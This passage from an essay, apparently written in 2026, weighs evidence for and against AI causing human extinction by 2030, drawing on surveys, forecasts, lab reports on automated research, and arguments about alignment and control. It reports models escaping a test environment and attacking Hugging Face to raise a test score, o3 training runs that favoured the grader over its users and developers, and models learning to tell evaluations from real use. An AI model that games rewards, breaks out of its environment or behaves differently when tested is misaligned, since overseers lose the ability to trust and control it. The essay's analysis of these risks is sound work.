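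But Coxon wrote "many", and a chief scientist is one person. The evidence about ordinary staff fits his description better. By the first evening, the share of employees who had signed the July letter was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI employs more people in jobs that have little to do with research, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. If only researchers signed, and they make up a third of Anthropic's staff, they would have to make up just 11% of OpenAI's staff to have signed at the same rate there. That would be about 1,200 people out of more than 10,000.

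The replies to the thread suggest the same, since Hubinger and Marks at Anthropic were much blunter about extinction than Wolfe and Steele at OpenAI. But there are too few replies to prove much, and some OpenAI employees have thought about disaster in detail. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), apparently by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, works through ways the arrival of AGI could go very badly for the United States or for humanity. The title matches Coxon's deadline, but the essay's timeframe is "the next decade or so".

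Some of the difference probably comes from which people move between the companies. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Jan Leike followed them in 2024, and Coxon later made the same move. If the most worried people keep leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, views at the two companies will differ even if neither company changes anyone's mind.

Coxon's explanation for why Anthropic keeps building, that people there understand the stakes but feel locked in a race, also seems to fit Pachocki at OpenAI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", but adds that he does not think a great acceleration is the right choice for the field as a whole. Coxon had thought that many people at OpenAI did not understand the stakes.

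## Do researchers and forecasters outside the companies share the belief?

Many AI researchers outside the frontier labs think the technology could one day wipe out humanity, but hardly anyone has asked them about this decade, and the few estimates they have given are low. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable over a century or more. In a forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 0.02% for extinction by 2030. The middle reading of Coxon's claim requires 1%, which is 50 times higher.

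Both studies are old by the standards of the field. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and the survey took place in October 2023.

### Where the 5% comes from

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent was asked two questions about the likelihood of disaster. One asked everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave human extinction as an example. The other had three versions, all about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one version.

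| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average, so a few very worried people can raise the mean a lot without moving the median. If ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. Without the person who said 80%, the mean drops to about 9% and the median stays at 5%. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical researcher, but it doesn't show how many researchers are much more worried. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

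The wording affected the answers. Extinction from losing control of AI got a higher median than extinction from AI by any cause, although a single cause can't be more likely than all causes together. Different people saw each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The deadline made almost no difference, perhaps because respondents expect nearly all the danger within a century. Or they may have had a rough sense of how worried they were and would have given a similar number for any period, in which case their answers can't be used to infer what they thought about 2030.

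Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. The response rate of about one in seven is another reason for caution, because people who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, nearly 1,400 published researchers, or 7% of those invited, would still have put it at 5% or more.

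### Newer surveys ask about something else

A University College London team avoided the framing problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", without mentioning extinction (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% brought up existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). More common worries included misinformation, job losses and surveillance.

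That headline is overstated. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. So the 3% is compatible with the 5% from AI Impacts, but it is evidence against the idea that researchers everywhere are privately terrified.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Neither result shows how likely the respondents think extinction is.

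*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey about national security, asked about disasters smaller than human extinction. In it, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe with ten million deaths by 2050. A third of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. That is closer to what Coxon's colleagues fear, though people could survive it.

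MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a period close to Coxon's, but its threshold for catastrophe is far lower than the death of everyone. Its panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses could count as catastrophic, according to *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A million people are about 0.01% of humanity, and a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone.

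### One in 5,000 or one in a million

The best evidence about extinction by 2030 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The institute counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians:

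| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Their estimates for 2030 differed by a factor of 200, but both groups thought extinction by then was very unlikely. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so replacing a few of them could have changed their median noticeably.

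Sceptical teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could use many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time.

The institute can't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for the later dates it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. They may have better judgment generally, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew each other's views.

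### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read, wrote and talked to each other for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

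Forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed very little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

The worried and sceptical groups could each summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

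The institute traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust for making predictions.

But the sceptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities might change their minds. One of the best tests the two groups found was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's models came partway to meeting this test in July 2026, when they escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, though they did so to get a better test score and not to survive. The institute expected even a clear result on one of these tests to narrow the gap of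 more than 20 percentage points by only about one point.

### Has progress overtaken the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Language models also beat expectations on three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

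The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the worried group had done about as well overall as the other group on the 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had answers by mid-2025. But the errors about AI matter most for Coxon's claim, because one reason to expect no extinction by 2030 was that sufficiently advanced AI wouldn't exist by then.

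After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%. If the experts' 0.02% for 2030 also tripled, it would be 0.06%. Assuming human-level AI by 2030 should raise it more than that, because in 2022 this would have been a much bigger surprise than human-level AI by 2070, but the estimate would have to rise fiftyfold to reach 1%.

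The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this by then at 0.08%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 1%.

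The median expert's figure for extinction by 2030 is therefore at most 1%, even if progress is rapid, and probably well below that. The question leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive, which would also count towards the middle reading of Coxon's claim.

These experts don't seem more afraid of mass death than the tournament's AI experts were in 2022. The earlier group's 0.35% by 2030 lies between the new panel's slow and rapid figures, and its 12% by 2100 is slightly above the new panel's rapid figure of 10%. The comparison is rough because the groups are made up of different people, but one might have expected four years of surprising progress to change the estimates more clearly. Amateur forecasters are in a similar range. Growiec and Prettner note in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) that on the prediction site Metaculus, AI accounted for about 3 percentage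 points of a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

The new panel may also be underestimating AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, the experts' median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

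### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Yudkowsky and Soares

The famous names in this debate disagree more widely than the survey medians suggest, and they rarely give a date.

Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", in The Next Web's paraphrase. The reported remark has no timeframe. Hubinger had just put the risk at 10% over the next ten years, while Hinton's own earlier estimate was 10% to 20% over thirty years. If Hinton was endorsing Hubinger's estimate, he had become more worried, but he may have been repeating his own.

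Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, estimated in 2023 a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). He based this on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. The decade ends in 2033 and applies to the arrival of the technology, not to the catastrophe, which might not kill everyone. He warned about extinction again in May 2026.

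LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% has no deadline either, but it is far below the middle reading's 1% whatever the date. Growiec and Prettner match his view to a scenario they call "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", which explains how he can believe in very capable machines without fearing them. Gary Marcus, another well-known critic of the industry, told Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans.

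Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%. He and his colleague there, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They are surer than Coxon about the outcome but don't commit to his date. On their view, the chance of extinction by 2030 is nearly the same as the chance that superintelligence arrives early enough to cause it.

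### Better informed, or selected for the belief?

Lab staff who back Coxon give much higher numbers than most outsiders. Marcus Williams of OpenAI went further than any of the colleagues quoted earlier. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Three years from September 2026 is before the end of the decade, so his estimate meets even the strong reading's 10% threshold unless a slowdown is nearly certain.

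People inside the labs see new models months before the public does, and outsiders have repeatedly underestimated what those models can do. Field also found that the experts who worried least knew least about AI safety. Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. But the causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

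Groups selected for their interest in AI risk can give very high estimates of it without any inside knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Most of these people had presumably never seen an unreleased model and had simply chosen to spend an evening on the subject. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the AI Impacts median.

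The labs' safety teams probably attract the same sort of person. The companies as a whole are harder to judge. They also attract people who are excited about AI, while some of the most frightened people refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave.

Inside knowledge is good evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether it would kill everyone. If a lab researcher and an outsider agree on how deadly superintelligence would be, but the researcher thinks it is ten times as likely to arrive by the end of the decade, the researcher will put the risk of extinction by then ten times as high. The researcher's better information about timing could explain that whole difference.

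It can't explain Williams's 70% as easily. If he expects extinction to come through superintelligence, he must think superintelligence is at least 70% likely to arrive within three years and, if it does, at least 70% likely to kill everyone in that time. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, even inside the labs, so the second estimate must depend mostly on arguments that outsiders have heard too.

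## Why would the danger come before 2030?

The argument for a danger this decade depends on six claims: AI takes over the work of AI research, progress speeds up, superintelligence follows before 2030, it isn't aligned, it gains the means to kill everyone, and nobody stops it in time. All six must be true for extinction to happen this way, so if any one of them is very unlikely, extinction by this route before 2030 is very unlikely too.

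The best-known version is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the scenario Coxon admires. It has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. Its claims about automated research were mostly conjecture when it came out, but there is now a good deal of evidence for them. There is much less evidence for its claims about what a superintelligence would do.

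### AI takes over the research

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work through many steps on their own) completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, in which case the models improved less than these figures suggest.

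The agents' performance also varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Here, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, which is a reason to treat it as rough.

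The strongest objection is that people still make the most important research decisions. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Researchers the company interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

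Judgment could hold everything else back, because the slowest remaining part of the work limits the whole. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated).

Automating a quarter of the work would make research 1.33 times as fast. Automating half would double the speed, and automating 95% would multiply it by 20. Most of the speedup therefore comes from the last few tasks, which probably need the best judgment.

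That gap may be closing. The same interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

### Does progress speed up?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval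 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI's help alone makes Anthropic's progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it used to be. This was much more than well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

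The estimate is fragile, though, because other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The best objection to METR's explanation comes from a blog post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic was just later to adopt the same technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the industry's acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four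 measures, a set of coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

METR partly accepts this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. The next year should help settle the question. If the acceleration came from a new training technique, Anthropic would keep improving at about twice its old rate, but if it came from AI that keeps getting better at research, the rate should rise to three or four times the old one.

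OpenAI's pretraining figures look more dramatic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's models predict OpenAI code they haven't seen. The measure, called perplexity or loss, falls as prediction improves. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks the data refute sceptics who used to say that pretraining had stopped improving models.

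But a sevenfold change in loss isn't sevenfold progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The trend in general capability indexes hasn't changed nearly as sharply as the trend in loss. METR's tentative explanation, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

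The sudden drop also has a possible explanation that requires no help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. That would be a one-time gain. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the explanation fits the timing.

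In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

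A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, but his statement is hard to reconcile with it unless things changed quickly or he was using the term loosely. The evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research at some labs, though nobody knows well by how much, and nobody has yet shown that this leads to further speed-ups.

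### From faster research to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the feedback will be strong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its automated ones. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be superintelligence or very close to it.

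Their forecasts have moved a lot:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
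| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the update's authors) |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for the automated coder earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but three months later they had changed them drastically. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's report implied at less than 4%.

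Forecasters should change their minds when they are surprised, so the revisions aren't a fault in themselves. But METR's report was the biggest reason for the latest one, and much of its evidence is redacted. METR used several methods, which mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of them extend the same recent trends at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If nostalgebraist is right about those trends, most of the methods give dates that are too early.

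Whether faster research leads to superintelligence depends on a race between two effects. Each advance makes AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Suppose every advance makes the researchers 20% more productive and the next one takes 10% more work. The next advance then arrives in

1.10 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.92

of the time. Starting from one advance a month, the steps get shorter so quickly that the formula fits an unlimited number into a single year. Something else, such as a shortage of chips, would obviously stop the process first, but it might get very far before then. If the next advance takes 30% more work instead, each step is about 8% slower than the last and the explosion never starts.

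Nobody knows which case applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of whether the feedback could sustain itself. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. In February, before the surprises of the summer and autumn, Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model and got a date after Coxon's deadline (*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026).

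Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody can score a business strategy or a political judgment the way they can score a proof. An AI might therefore be superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain mediocre at much of what running the world requires.

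Newport likewise doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too "jagged". The gap between OpenAI's 79% and 25% success rates fits that description. However, much of AI research can be scored, for example by whether a change to the training method lowers the loss. So this gap may slow AI down in politics and business but not in AI research, where the feedback starts.

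### Would it be aligned?

No leading lab claims to know how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "given our uncertainties about alignment", developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

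The worry has some experimental support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of the o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often. More training had made the model care more about the score, or at least behave as if it did.

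This is the problem Coxon raised about a "superintelligent RL run". A model that pursues a high score has a reason to behave well only where it expects to be graded. The experiment included no safety training, so it shows what behavior reinforcement learning encourages, not how released models behave. Pursuing a high score is also very different from trying to kill people.

Tests are meanwhile becoming less informative. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI investigators compare 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. Coxon had described the same thing from his own work.

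The most hopeful evidence is that AI can do alignment research too. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that agents doing alignment research at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this works on larger models, the automation that brings superintelligence sooner could also help researchers find ways to align it sooner.

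The agents had a measurable score to improve, but the failure people fear most is one that a capable model hides so well that no score reveals it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the chasm, AI will speed up capability research more than the hardest parts of alignment research, which would make their reason for doubting superintelligence a reason to worry about it.

Everyday experience with today's agents has been reassuring so far. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incidents. This is good evidence about current coding agents, but weaker evidence about a system that can recognise and evade the scan.

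### Could it kill everyone?

Most of the named critics focus on this step. Gary Marcus, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill every human, published a rebuttal of Coxon's CNN interview. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) wants anyone who predicts extinction to explain how it would happen. He calls the usual answer, that a powerful enough AI would figure it out, "magic, not technology".

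In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Hamiel also thinks a person would notice the malfunctioning factory well before then. He responds to fears that AI will manipulate people by saying that AI is itself easy to manipulate. He objects to surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment.

Hamiel quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which examined several scenarios. RAND could not show that AI could definitely create an extinction threat in any of them, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks people exaggerate tiny probabilities of this kind. But RAND could have been unable to rule out extinction whether its probability was 0.001% or 10%, so the report doesn't support Hamiel's view that the risk is "minuscule" any more than it supports Hubinger's estimate.

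Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, gives the most substantial version of the argument. Cantrill builds computers for a living and knows that engineering takes more than intelligence. Somebody has to act in the physical world, find out what went wrong and try again. Robots can't do this today, and he sees no sign that they will be able to by the dates forecast for extinction. Digital systems have only the power over physical things that people have given them. He also notes that Coxon cites attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating, and is not an expert on either.

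People who believe in the danger can fairly argue that they don't need to know how AI would kill everyone to predict that it could, just as a chess player can predict losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. A player who could predict the moves would be as good as the grandmaster. But even a grandmaster can't win from a hopeless position, and nobody knows whether killing every human within a few years is possible at all.

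Robots are also less essential than Cantrill suggests. An AI with money could pay people to do laboratory work, and each of them might see only a harmless part of it. The mirror bacteria Amodei discusses would spread without machines once somebody had made them. These routes are speculative, but slow progress in robotics wouldn't rule them out.

Cantrill's argument is stronger on timing. A superintelligence would run on chips and electricity that people produce, so it would soon shut down if it killed everyone before machines could do that work. An AI that cared about its own future would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, perhaps for many years. That reason wouldn't restrain a terrorist using AI or a system that caused the disaster by mistake.

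### Would nobody stop it?

According to Newport, the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, no guardrails and hardly any limits on what it may execute. It runs for days without supervision. The agents behind the summer's hacking attacks were of this kind. Newport contrasts them with standard coding agents, which have long lists of forbidden commands. He believes Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon the dangerous kind while losing almost none of their projected revenue.

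Newport is right that people choose to build these systems, and a lab could probably remove the hacking tools without losing much. But AI takes over AI research by working unsupervised for long periods. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. If OpenAI stopped such work, it would have to give up the automated researcher it is trying to build. So Newport's remedy is available, but the labs would lose far more by adopting it than he suggests.

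Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expects less drastic measures to be enough. According to The Next Web, he called the fears a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit the harm. Companies lose business when their products hurt customers, but the market also rewards whoever releases the best model first, and it can't penalize anyone after an extinction. Michael's argument therefore depends mostly on cooperation and government engagement, and he could point to little of either when he made it, two days after Coxon's thread.

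Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules before Coxon resigned. In November, Pachocki proposed more specifically that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate.

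Kaplan himself points out a weakness in a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, so labs could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage that taught o3 to please its grader. Lorica notes that labs could also use the time to invent better training methods, then advance faster when the limit rises.

Restricting work on one AI model can shift computing power to others and hardly reduce the total amount of training. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on it into more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. The restriction did what it was meant to do for Astra, but researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

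Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. A hospital or a ministry takes years to reorganise around a new tool, however good it is. If superintelligence needed institutions to hand over control before it could do much damage, their slowness would protect everyone for a while.

But the chain starts inside the labs, where adoption has been very fast. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. An AI that attacked computer networks or stole money wouldn't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Slow institutions also take longer to build defences. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

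Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause now, followed by an international agreement. They worry that a misaligned AI that does research would shape all its successors, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Their argument depends heavily on timing, because a pause that takes four years to negotiate would be useful if superintelligence arrives in 2035 but too late if it arrives in 2028.

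### Which claim do people disagree about most?

People disagree less than they used to about when superintelligence will arrive. If a forecaster close to the AI Futures Project gave it a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 and a cautious forecaster gave it 20%, their estimates would differ by only a factor of three.

The disagreement about what would follow is far larger. Geoffrey Irving put the risk at 50% if somebody builds superintelligence, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even in its scenario of rapid progress. The comparison is rough, because Irving's estimate has no deadline and the institute's scenario could fall short of superintelligence. Still, those differences don't easily account for a fiftyfold gap, which reflects disagreement about alignment, the means to kill and the chance of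 stopping the system in time.

The two sides also tend to argue about different parts of the argument. Hubinger and Pachocki talk mainly about alignment, while Marcus, Hamiel and Cantrill talk mainly about whether an AI could kill everyone. Proof that a superintelligence would disobey wouldn't answer Cantrill's question about how it could build anything. If he is right that robots are years away, the system could still disobey. Of the three later claims, the one about alignment has at least some experimental evidence. The claim that an AI could kill every human has almost none, so it is the most open to doubt.

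### How long after superintelligence?

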